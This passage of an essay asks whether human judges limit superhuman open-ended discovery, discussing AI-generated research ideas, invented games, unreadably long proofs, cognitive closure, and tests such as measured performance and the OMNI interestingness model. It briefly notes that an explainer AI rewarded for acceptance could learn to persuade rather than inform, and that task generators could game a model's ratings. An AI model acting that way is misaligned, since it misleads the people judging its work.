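The system generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 of them were not near-duplicates of others. Language models were poor at choosing among the ideas. The human reviewers agreed with each other only modestly, and the best model judge agreed with them even less often.

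*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either a human or a machine idea. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores were generally lower than for the original proposals, but the machine ideas fell significantly more than the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

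The reviewers' error was false acceptance, the opposite of the error in the limit argument. They overvalued strange machine ideas, probably because someone reading a proposal can imagine that the experiment will work, while a finished paper has to report whether it did. Human proposers may have dropped similarly weak ideas before writing anything down, since researchers who have run many experiments can often tell which ones will fail.

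Still, after testing, the machine's ideas were roughly as good as those of working researchers. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at predicting which of their ideas will work. But an arbiter who kept the ideas that scored highest for novelty would have kept too many from the machine, and finding this out took more than 4,300 hours of expert work. If few proposals are good, such mistakes are likely to waste more work when a machine can write thousands overnight.

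People had chosen the seven topics, and everyone agreed on what a successful result would look like. When a machine invents a concept, its judges may have neither a topic chosen by people nor an agreed standard for success.

### A game as deep as Go

In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis called move 37 a glimpse of creativity but wrote that true invention would require more than a new strategy for Go. An AI would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go itself. Nobody would have asked for that particular game, and beating an opponent at it would not prove its quality, so it is unclear how anyone would know that an AI had passed this test.

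Elegance is the easiest part to judge, because people can read the rules and see how short they are. Depth takes longer, but a computer can help. One could train increasingly strong programs on the game and count the levels at which the stronger program reliably beats the weaker one. Noughts and crosses has very few such levels, because two careful players always draw, while Go has a great many. This measure is not enough by itself, because a contest to recite the digits of pi also has unlimited levels of skill, and hardly anyone would want to study it.

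Computers have invented games that people chose to play. Cameron Browne's program Ludi, described in his 2008 doctoral thesis, combined and altered the rules of existing board games. It then played the new games against itself and scored them on dozens of qualities, such as how long the outcome stayed uncertain. Browne had asked people to rank existing games and used their preferences to weight these qualities. Ludi produced 1,389 games and rated 19 of them playable. The most successful, Yavalath, went on sale in 2009. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first, so a player can win by threatening a four that the opponent can block only by making three. People could see the appeal of that trick within a game or two, though few would claim that Yavalath is as deep as Go.

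People might have to play a deeper game for years before anyone understood what was good about it. Machines could shorten that period. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik changed the rules of chess in nine ways, for example by forbidding castling, and trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version. Kramnik, a former world champion, could then look at expert games in a variant that people had hardly played and say which patterns he found attractive. Machines could also produce expert games for a completely new game, but somebody would first have to become good at it to judge them, whereas Kramnik could draw on a lifetime of ordinary chess.

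Players' judgments of a new game after only a week are therefore unreliable. Someone who had never heard of Go and saw only its rules and a few beginners' games might well dismiss it as slow and confusing, even though Hassabis uses Go as his standard. A better test would follow a group of players for a year or more. If studying the machine's games kept improving their play, and they still met positions that surprised them, the game would be both learnable and novel for them, as the formal definition requires. Whether it was also worthy of study would depend partly on whether they wanted to continue.

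Even then, the players could report only that the game had been worth a year of their time. People have played Go for well over two thousand years, and part of its worth comes from what they have added to it, including openings, proverbs and famous matches. A new game would start without these, and would need many willing players to find out how much they could add to it. An AI that can invent one such game can probably invent thousands, and most would never have enough players for anyone to judge them properly.

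## Whether some discoveries are permanently beyond human understanding

If a machine invents thousands of games, there may never be enough players to judge them all, but a patient player could probably come to understand any one of them. Premise (3) of the limit argument is the stronger claim that beyond some point people cannot understand a machine's discoveries, and whether it is true depends on what "cannot" means.

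### Four meanings of "people cannot understand it"

In the mildest sense, a discovery is beyond human understanding if nobody understands it yet. Nobody could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it came out, but that is already changing. In the note that announced it, Alpöge (2026) called the argument "incredibly long" and predicted that it would become massively simpler. He also gave number theorists a clue to how it works by tracing it to Sergei Stepanov's proof for a related problem, which counts some points several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated counting, so Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum of length X.

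Twelve days later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average of a sum over certain primes. Holtz did not prove the arithmetic bound that the derivation needs, and most of the difficulty may lie in proving it. Still, Rubinstein's guide had left thirteen claims unproved, so readers now have a shorter route to the hard part. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

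A group may also be able to understand all of a discovery that is too much for any one person. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one large case was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in about 1,200 pages. When understanding is divided like this, each specialist can vouch for a part, but nobody is well placed to see that the parts cover everything. The Riemann proof may need a similar division of labour. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

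Other discoveries may take longer than a lifetime. Landymore reported that the Riemann proof was 60,000 pages long. One person would need about 16 years to read it at ten pages a day, or about 82 years at two pages a day, which is more realistic for difficult mathematics. A hundred people each reading ten pages a day could split it up and finish in two months, but none of them would have read the whole proof. Reading the 200-terabyte record for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem would take one person about 18 million years at ten pages a day, with 3,000 characters to a page.

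Finally, people might never understand a discovery, no matter how long they had, how many of them worked on it, or how well someone taught them. Only this obstacle would set a fixed limit. The others shrink when people find shorter proofs, invent better notation or organize themselves better, so anyone who argues for a limit based on those obstacles has to show that people won't make such improvements fast enough.

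### Whether a shorter explanation must exist

Mathematicians have shortened many long proofs, but logicians have known since the 1930s that not every long proof has a readable version, if "readable version" means a short proof from the same axioms.

Kurt Gödel showed how to construct examples. Take Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and consider the statement G:

*Peano arithmetic has no proof of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

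Let G be the statement that G has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If Peano arithmetic had such a short proof of G, it could also prove that the short proof exists, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. It would then prove that G is false and contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no short proof exists, and G is true. Peano arithmetic can prove G by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G. But that proof is longer than a googolplex symbols, far too long to fit in the observable universe.

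The few lines in the last paragraph are enough to understand why G is true. The explanation is short because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove. In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed that adding any axiom that such a system cannot already prove gives some of its old theorems much shorter proofs, and that no computable function limits how much shorter. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a computer-checked version of their theorem.

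G is an artificial statement about its own proofs, but Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One is about trees, which are networks without loops. It states that there is a number n such that, in any sequence of n trees where the kth tree has at most k + 10 points, one tree fits inside a later one in a precise sense. Its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on symbols, with a thousand 2s in all, but the proof is short if axioms about infinite sets of numbers are allowed.

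So a person who faces an impossibly long proof may need a new idea rather than more time. But new axioms do not remove the problem for good. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) gives the general result that, in ordinary logic, any computable rule for predicting the length of a proof from the length of a statement will fail for some provable statements, which have no proof within the predicted length. If the rule always worked, a program could decide whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. The same reasoning applies to stronger systems, provided that they are consistent and a program can list their axioms. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, shows that there is an upper limit for theorems of a given length, but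 it is uncomputable, so it is little use to someone deciding whether to keep looking for a shorter proof.

*Godel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar* concludes that humankind will never have enough time to prove some provable theorems. Machines could not write out a proof that needs a googolplex of symbols either, because no computer could store it. The proofs relevant to a permanent limit on human understanding are those short enough for a machine to write but too long for people to read. The record 200-terabyte proof is one of these, and nobody knows whether the same theorem has a short proof.

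Mathematicians already understand how Heule, Kullmann and Marek divided the problem into cases, and why ruling out every case settles it. There may be no deeper reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825. If there is none, a superhuman mathematician would have checked more of the cases than human mathematicians have, but would not know any better why the number is 7,825. Machines can't know an explanation that doesn't exist any more than people can, so the lack of one alone doesn't make a discovery something that machines can understand and people can't.

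### Concepts that people might be unable to form

A more serious reason to think people might never understand something is that they might lack the necessary concepts. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. He defined a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead to an understanding of it. A monkey presumably cannot learn what an electron is, no matter how much training it gets. McGinn thought that people similarly cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness.

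McGinn argued that some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, and considered how people could form a concept of it. People learn about their experiences through introspection, but not about how these experiences depend on the brain. They learn about cells and electrical signals in space by observing the brain, and the further concepts they infer from these observations are also physical. He concluded that the explanation is beyond human minds, though it is not supernatural and another kind of mind might find it simple.

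The weakest step in McGinn's argument is the claim about inferred concepts. Physicists developed the concepts of curved spacetime and quantum states to explain ordinary measurements, and neither concept much resembles anything they had observed. McGinn would need to show that no equally radical idea could connect the brain with experience, and people's failure to find one is only weak evidence that none could.

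McGinn later extended his pessimism to other philosophical problems. He started from Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which they can't. Diana Pérez explains that one of his main reasons for this pessimism was that the mind consists of modules, each specialized for particular tasks. She argues that this reasoning is inconclusive. Modern mathematics also counts against a simple version of it, since people did not evolve a special ability to do algebraic geometry, yet some do it well.

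Vlerick and Boudry's objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* matters more for human arbiters. They distinguish being unable to reach a true theory from being unable to grasp it in a psychologically satisfying way. McGinn wants to establish the first, they argue, but his reasons support only the second. Nobody can picture 24-dimensional space, for example, but in 2016 five mathematicians proved which way of packing spheres in it is densest. Other mathematicians could check and admire the proof without being able to picture the result either.

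Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, people could recognize the value of a theory of it that they could not grasp. Suppose a machine produced such a theory, and it correctly predicted which patients under anaesthetic would later report having been aware. Doctors would have an excellent reason to keep it, because they know what it is supposed to explain and a hospital can test its predictions. Closure of this kind makes premise (3) true in one sense, but people can still judge the theory's value unless premise (2) requires them to grasp it fully.

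A discovery would be much harder to judge if people could grasp neither the question nor the answer. A monkey does not wonder what electrons are. If human minds have similar blind spots, people cannot give an example, because describing the question would show that they had at least partly grasped it. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that such questions don't exist, but it also means that nobody can cite one to support the limit argument.

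### Computations that nobody can survey

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a certain time if that person does not know every part of it that is relevant to whether its result is justified. In 2009 he added a stronger notion, calling a process *essentially* opaque to a person if human nature makes it impossible for them to know every relevant part. He was thinking mainly of computer simulations. A simulation with 10¹⁸ steps would take a person about 32 billion years to check at one step a second, even if each step were simple arithmetic that the person could understand.

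Humphreys was surely right that nobody can follow such a computation from beginning to end, but people can understand a process without knowing every step. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes a million single-digit multiplications. Hardly anyone would want to check them all, but anyone who knows why the method works understands the answer as well as they understand 12 × 13. Whether such a computation is beyond human understanding therefore depends largely on whether the individual steps are still "relevant" in Humphreys's sense once someone has understood and checked the general method.

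Computations that have no such summary are harder cases. A neural network's output may depend on millions of small influences, each of which means little on its own. Grandmasters have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, which shows that people can sometimes extract a useful pattern without following the whole calculation. But the researchers had selected concepts that seemed teachable, and other parts of the program's skill may not reduce to anything a person could remember. A player might then learn which moves AlphaZero plays in particular positions without ever learning to predict its move in a new one.

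People can still value the output of a process they don't understand. Anyone can compare yesterday's weather forecast with today's weather, and forecasters could discover that a new model is better long before they knew why. Opacity is a bigger problem when there are no results to check the output against, as with a simulation of the climate in 200 years or a mathematical concept that nobody has used.

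### Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch rejects permanent limits on human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument at length.

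Deutsch considers two ways a human brain might fall short. It might be too slow or have too little memory, but then people can use computers, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. He says brains and computers are already universal in what they can compute, meaning that they could run any program with enough time and memory. Alternatively, human brains might lack some ability that no amount of speed or memory could replace. Deutsch thinks proposing such a limit amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

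His first point works well against Humphreys's barrier and against very long proofs, as long as external memory helps people understand. One reader in the discussion doubts this, arguing that a person with a large enough notebook could calculate a huge number from its definition without being able to form any opinion about the result. Another compares such a person to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following instructions. If the notebook contains most of the work, perhaps only the person and notebook together understand it.

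That objection is strongest when the person just follows instructions. A mathematician with a notebook usually looks for patterns instead. She might notice that three lines of a calculation have the same form and name that form, so she no longer has to remember the lines. Deutsch is right that this process has no known stopping point, but it depends on finding patterns a person can hold in mind, and universal computation doesn't guarantee that every explanation breaks down into such patterns. The hypothetical Wikipedia reader whose memory fills up could keep notes, but notes on a forgotten subject help only if the reader can relearn it quickly enough to use it.

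The second half of Deutsch's argument is less convincing. McGinn says only that human beings cannot form the concepts that explain consciousness, not that it is inexplicable. A physical brain with different abilities would be no more supernatural than a bat that navigates by echoes. Deutsch could reply that people can simulate any such brain, because universal computers can simulate any physical system. But whoever ran the simulation would still need to learn from it, and the monkey would still not understand electrons if someone gave it a computer that simulated a physicist.

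One participant imagines adding hardware to a brain so gradually that it becomes part of the person's mind. The enhanced person might come to understand anything, but might still be unable to explain it to their earlier self. This supports Deutsch's view only if "people" includes people with enhanced brains. Even then, it would not help an arbiter who has to use the brain she has now.

Deutsch also guesses that any true AI would be a person in his sense, a general-purpose explainer with no qualitative advantage over human beings. If he is right, people could eventually understand any explanation a machine produced, and premise (3) is false in its permanent sense. Neither he nor McGinn has strong evidence. People can now explain far more than their ancestors could, which favours Deutsch, but the record would look much the same if human understanding had a limit that people had not yet reached.

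Whether some discoveries are permanently beyond human understanding may not matter to people who have to judge them in practice. Suppose a machine makes one important discovery a week, and people need a year to understand each one. After ten years, the machine has made about 520 discoveries and people have understood 10. Working in order, they would understand the 520th after 520 years. People could eventually understand any given discovery, but they would never understand the newest ones, and the backlog would keep growing. More teams would help, unless the machine also sped up.

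A judge who must decide this week which discovery to build on can read about 70 pages before the deadline. Knowing that she could in principle understand all 60,000 pages does not help her choose which ones to read. Premise (3) can therefore be false as a claim about what people could ever understand and still be true of nearly everything she has to judge. Her problem is speed, and she might ease it by asking for a summary or a test, or by postponing the decision. None of these would help with a discovery she could never understand.

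### Chiang's interpreters and Litt's library

Two imagined futures show what people might still do if machines or enhanced minds were far ahead. The first, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000), is a mock editorial in *Nature*, set 25 years after anyone last submitted original research to the journal. Science is now done by "metahumans", whose parents gave them gene therapy before their brains began to form, and who share their findings from brain to brain. Translations of the latest results puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary humans.

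Human scientists have become interpreters of metahuman work. Some study the translated texts, and experiments have recently confirmed one reading of ten-year-old papers on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A few try to work out from a distance what metahuman laboratories are doing with a portable neutrino detector, itself a metahuman invention that nobody fully understands. Critics compare this work to studying how to smelt bronze when steel tools are available.

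Chiang's humans can no longer follow current science, but they can still see much of its value. They know that the detector works, they benefit from metahuman technology, and they can test whether they have read an old paper correctly. They might even notice value that metahumans miss. In the editorial's example, metahumans might never think of a treatment that gradually raises an adult's mind to the metahuman level, because they do not need it. Understanding more therefore does not guarantee better judgement about what is worth pursuing, at least when the judges have different needs. However, Chiang's humans do not decide what metahuman science builds on, so it can advance whether or not they appreciate it.

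The mathematician Daniel Litt is more optimistic in his 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the essay's central idea, a library where superintelligent AIs have put every possible proof. Human mathematicians could no longer write a new one, but Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". He says his job would not change at all, because he already spends it trying to understand things.

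Litt assumes that the proofs are correct and that people can understand enough of them to make the effort worthwhile. The first assumption was far from true of AI output when he wrote. He was responding to First Proof, an early-2026 test in which AI systems together solved perhaps eight of ten research problems but also produced, in his words, "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Formal proof has since made it much easier to exclude incorrect proofs. The second assumption is reasonable for much of mathematics, and it doesn't require every book in the library to be readable. A mathematician reading ten pages a day for 50 years would read only about 180,000 pages, so she could have a happy career without ever opening a book that was beyond her.

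However, she would have to find the right books. A complete library would contain a proof that 4,817 + 2,305 = 7,122, and another for every other sum, so a book taken at random would almost certainly be worthless. She could look up a famous conjecture by name, but not a question that no person had ever asked. If the AIs made a catalogue of the most interesting books, she would depend on their taste, or on how well they had learned hers. Without a catalogue, she would probably start with subjects she knew and move on to neighbouring shelves, so she might miss the best mathematics in the library if it was not near anything she recognized.

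## Whether human judgement stops open-ended search at the superhuman level

Doctors who rejected Semmelweis's theory could still adopt chlorine washing, because they could count how many patients died. Counting deaths was an *indirect test*, a way to judge something without understanding it. Winning games is such a test in Go, and formal proof is one in mathematics. If people can find good indirect tests for a machine's other discoveries, they can keep those discoveries without knowing why they work. In that case, premise (2) of the limit argument is false unless it requires very little understanding. If engineers use the test alone to select artifacts, premise (1) is false too, because the system can then build on an artifact that nobody finds interesting.

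### Measured performance

The most direct test of an invention is to measure how well it works. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used software to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. The existing LIGO detectors send laser light along two four-kilometre arms and compare the light that returns. Krenn and colleagues started instead from a grid of mirrors and beamsplitters. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the software could change the layout by changing the settings.

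A simulator calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. The software mostly tried to improve its best designs but occasionally worked on weaker ones. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector. The researchers had first optimized Voyager's own settings for the same frequencies, so a new design could beat it only by having a better layout. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers 4.1³ times the volume of space, so it might observe about 69 times as many of these events.

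The software kept these designs regardless of whether people liked them, and the physicists did not like them at first. Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that he would have called one design "ridiculous" if a student had proposed it. His team needed months to work out that the design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before detecting it. The 2023 paper explains three of the designs part by part. But Krenn and Champion (2026) write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that after half a year of analysis the physicists still did not understand the big picture behind the designs, although anyone could recompute the designs' performance.

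Engineers at Princeton are in a similar position with radio chips. Kaushik Sengupta's group starts from the performance a chip should have and uses AI to work backwards to a circuit (Princeton University, 2025). The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer. The AI also produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct, according to SciTechDaily.

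A measurement can show that a design works when its own creators would have rejected it. Krenn's group asked its software for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never interacted, which physicists had known how to do since the 1990s. The software's design looked nothing like the known method, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine he was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024 a team in China reported that they had built the experiment and that the design worked.

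Scores can also mislead. When Krenn and colleagues calculated the sensitivity at fewer frequencies, the software produced designs with extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. These scored well but were not good detectors. The researchers had also left out noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When they added it after the search, some of their simplified designs turned out to be far too noisy, and they had to optimize these again with a minimum distance between mirrors of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres.

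The physicists could find both problems without understanding the designs, because they knew how detectors work in general and therefore what else to measure. People who rely on an indirect test still have to understand the test, which is harder in a field where nobody knows what can go wrong.

Judging designs by performance discards those that score badly on the chosen measure but contain an idea that would be valuable elsewhere. An impatient judge would lose more. In the detector search, the software went through periods of negligible improvement before finding each new strategy, so anyone who stopped it during one of those periods would have missed the later strategies. Judging by performance doesn't work for something like a new mathematical definition, which has no performance to measure.

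### Reference answers

A judge who already knows the answer to a problem can compare it with the machine's answer and ignore the reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents this way on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Experts contributed the problems and solutions, and the team reworded the questions where necessary so that the answers were numbers an agent could not easily guess. One problem required an agent to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four and then solve the new equations numerically.

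OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web. The team first took several of these answers for errors because they disagreed with the experts' solutions, but the experts rechecked their work and found subtle mistakes in their own solutions in every case. The only problem Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the problem's solution involved some play on the wording of the question.

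The test at first rejected correct answers because the answer key contained mistakes that the machine had avoided. This can happen wherever a machine becomes better than its examiners. Chandra and colleagues found the mistakes by rechecking the disagreements, which was manageable because Astra's answers so rarely differed from the key. The weakest agent, GLM 5.3, got 29 of the 50 problems wrong even by the corrected key. Experts rechecking their solutions to those 29 would have spent a lot of time confirming that they had been right. People understandably stop rechecking when a machine is usually wrong, and then they miss the times when it is right. They also have no reason to recheck when the machine's answer contains the same mistake as the key.

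Reference answers exist only for problems that someone has already solved, so they cannot confirm a discovery beyond human knowledge. A machine that matches them does give people a reason to trust it on similar unsolved problems, but that trust should weaken as the problems become less similar. The 50 calculations applied known techniques and did not require great originality, so Astra's near-perfect score is little evidence about whether its ideas for a new physical theory would be good.

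### Explanations by another AI

People who can't measure a result or look up the answer may be able to ask another machine to explain it. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" for science that would answer questions, draw diagrams and set exercises. They point out that people learn from each other by talking, without examining each other's neurons, so an explanation may be more useful than looking inside the machine that made the discovery. They had seen no practical work on such a system. Mathematicians have since asked general-purpose models for explanations. Moshkovitz, for example, asked one about the strange new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

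A person who relies on a model's explanation of a discovery may judge the explanation instead of the discovery. She may reject a valuable result as routine if the model leaves out the one unfamiliar idea because it is hard to put simply, or accept a worthless result if the model makes it sound profound. The danger grows if training rewards the model whenever she accepts a result, because the model would then be rewarded as much for persuading her as for informing her.

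A theory of scientific understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which Krenn and Champion discuss, provides one way to catch bad explanations. De Regt and Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognize without exact calculations. After hearing how a new detector works, a physicist could predict whether each of 20 changes to the design would improve its sensitivity, then check her predictions with the simulator. Someone who was only guessing would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts. If the physicist does that well, she has learned something real about the design. If she does no better than chance, either the explanation is wrong or she hasn't understood it.

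Engineers can also design a system to produce results that need less explanation. Krenn's early program MELVIN designed quantum experiments that took him and his colleagues days or weeks to understand, but according to Scientific American, they could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. THESEUS represents an experiment as a network of points and lines and removes the parts that the result doesn't need. However, to get a simpler version of the neutron-star detector, Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity of the original.

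### Later usefulness and second looks

People can also wait to see whether an artifact proves useful. If an obscure lemma in the Riemann proof shortened 300 other proofs, mathematicians would have a reason to study it even if they could not understand the lemma's own proof. This test suits new concepts especially well, because nobody has to say in advance what they are for.

But an artifact can prove useful only if someone uses it. Under premise (1), the system builds only on what people have already judged interesting, so it would never use an artifact that nobody had judged. The designers would have to relax that rule, for example by letting the system build on any new artifact for a limited number of rounds. Usefulness can also be circular, since a million worthless theorems may all depend on one another. The number of later results that use an artifact therefore means little unless people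 want some of those results for another reason.

Some uses take decades to appear. The strange detector with the three-kilometre ring probably relied on a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari's team could make that connection because the old work was still on record. Krenn and colleagues have likewise published all of their own designs in an online collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, where other physicists can look for tricks that its creators missed and anyone with a better simulator can score the designs again.

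People can store far more artifacts than they can examine. Suppose a system archives 1,000 unjudged artifacts a week, and people have time to examine 10 of them, chosen at random. They will see no more than 1% of what the system has made, however long they continue. Second looks work better when something prompts them, such as a new test that a computer can run on the whole archive. They also depend on what people archive. The Detector Zoo contains only designs that beat the baseline, so people can't use it to reconsider designs left out because the measurements underrated them.

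### OMNI's model of human taste

All these tests leave open which problems a system should work on in the first place. The most direct attempt to automate that choice is OMNI, which stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". Zhang and colleagues reasoned that language models have read so much human writing that they should be able to predict what people would find interesting. They used this to choose practice tasks for an AI agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated world. Their method repeats four steps:

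1. Measure how often the agent has recently succeeded at each task, and compare this with a slower-moving average. A task gets a high weight if the agent's success rate is changing quickly, which means that the agent is learning the task or forgetting it.
2. Give a language model a description of the world and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and ask which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
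3. Multiply the weight of every task that the model calls boring by 0.001.
4. Choose the next practice tasks at random, in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the agent is playing a game like Minecraft, and learning progress alone gives weights of 5 to "collect 7 wood", 3 to "make a stone pickaxe" and 2 to "collect iron". The agent would then spend half its practice on collecting wood. If it can already collect wood and the model classifies "collect 7 wood" as boring, that task's weight falls to 0.005 and its share of practice to about 0.1%.

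Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting more of the same material, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. BabyAI is a small grid of rooms in which the agent follows up to five instructions in a row, such as "go to a red ball". AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. There, GPT-4 proposed the tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded.

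The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks the agent learned over ten runs.

| World | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (15 interesting tasks) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364 tasks) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (unlimited tasks) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, and at least 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI also did almost as well as a comparison version in which an ideal judge picked the interesting tasks. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the researchers tested each method only on tasks it had sampled. The other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, many of them too difficult, so OMNI's advantage there came partly from proposing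 tasks the agent could learn.

In 2024 Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune followed this with OMNI-EPIC, which extends the approach to environments written as code. Other researchers have since tried models as judges in less tidy settings, with mixed results. When models replaced people on Picbreeder, they kept publishing images of foxes until the researchers gave them different personalities. In theoretical physics, Chandra and colleagues had the impression, which they could not quantify, that agents asked to propose new problems dwelt on details a human might find uninteresting.

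### Whether the model inherits human limits

A model of human taste lacks some human limitations. It can read a 60,000-page proof far faster than a person, and it does not get bored after 20 rounds. If people overlook a discovery only because they have no time to examine it, such a model might find it.

But the model learned its standards from human writing, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt its judgement in areas people have not explored. They accept that OMNI works in practice, but add that current models have no special insight into what they themselves could learn next, so they have to judge new material as an outside observer would.

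A language model trained on everything that biologists had published by 1890 would probably have predicted that biologists would not find Mendel's paper very interesting. That prediction would have been correct, even though the paper turned out to be important. Researchers could run a similar experiment by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it to rank ideas that were obscure at the time. If it identified the ideas that later proved important better than the experts of the day had, it would have learned something more general than those experts' opinions. The OMNI experiments could not show this, because people already understood every task in them.

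Zhang and colleagues also expect any such model to develop faults once a system optimizes for its ratings. A task generator trained on those ratings might learn to produce tasks that the model wrongly rates as interesting. The researchers propose to keep correcting the model with new human judgements. This should remove many errors, but it also means that people again set the standard, with whatever blind spots they have.

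In Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI has some protection against those blind spots because it multiplies the weight of a task labelled boring by 0.001 rather than zero. A thousand tasks that the model wrongly labelled boring would together get as much practice as one interesting task with the same learning progress. The kitchen version lacks this protection because a task that the model never proposes has no weight.

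### Stopping, slowing or steering the search

Human arbiters might only slow a system down, or steer it towards what people can learn. These conclusions are much weaker than the limit argument's conclusion that human arbiters stop the system, and they require weaker assumptions.

| Conclusion | What it requires | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People stop the search | Premise (1) without exceptions, premise (2) even when indirect tests are available, and premise (3) for every route to further progress | The search levels off under human judges, whatever help they get, but continues when something else does the selecting |
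| People slow the search | Premise (1), and judges who take time or make mistakes | Time spent on each decision, and the share of good artifacts that judges reject |
| People steer the search | Premise (1), and judges who tend to prefer what they can follow | A difference in kind between what the system makes and what people keep |

The evidence so far suggests that human judgement does not completely stop open-ended search at the superhuman level, at least in fields with good indirect tests. Physicists kept detector designs they could not explain, and number theorists welcomed a proof they could not read. It is less clear whether the same holds for new concepts and questions, which are harder to test.

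Even if people could understand every artifact, their mistakes could nearly stop a search if rejections were final. Suppose a discovery depends on a chain of 100 earlier artifacts, and the arbiter accepts each valuable artifact with probability 90%. If there is only one route and the system deletes whatever she rejects, the whole chain survives with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If an archive instead sends each rejected artifact to a second judge, who is equally good and makes independent mistakes, each artifact survives with probability 99% and the chain with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the system can keep resubmitting an artifact to new judges until one accepts it, the chain always survives, and judging it takes an average of about 111 decisions instead of 100.

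Human judgement will almost certainly slow the search somewhat. A machine that needs an hour for each of 100 steps could finish in about four days, but if a person takes a week to approve each step before the next can start, the work would take nearly two years. Engineers could avoid most of that delay by having a computer run the tests, or by letting the machine continue while the person reviews earlier steps.

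There are also signs that human judgement steers the search. Krenn and Champion report that psychologists commonly describe interest as a combination of novelty and comprehensibility, in which people need the *impression* that they could understand the idea. This condition is weaker than premise (2), because the impression can be wrong. A physicist might be drawn to a design she will never fully understand, or ignore one she could have understood in an afternoon. People also steer the search when they build a program like THESEUS to produce readable results, or give up half of a detector's sensitivity for a simpler layout.

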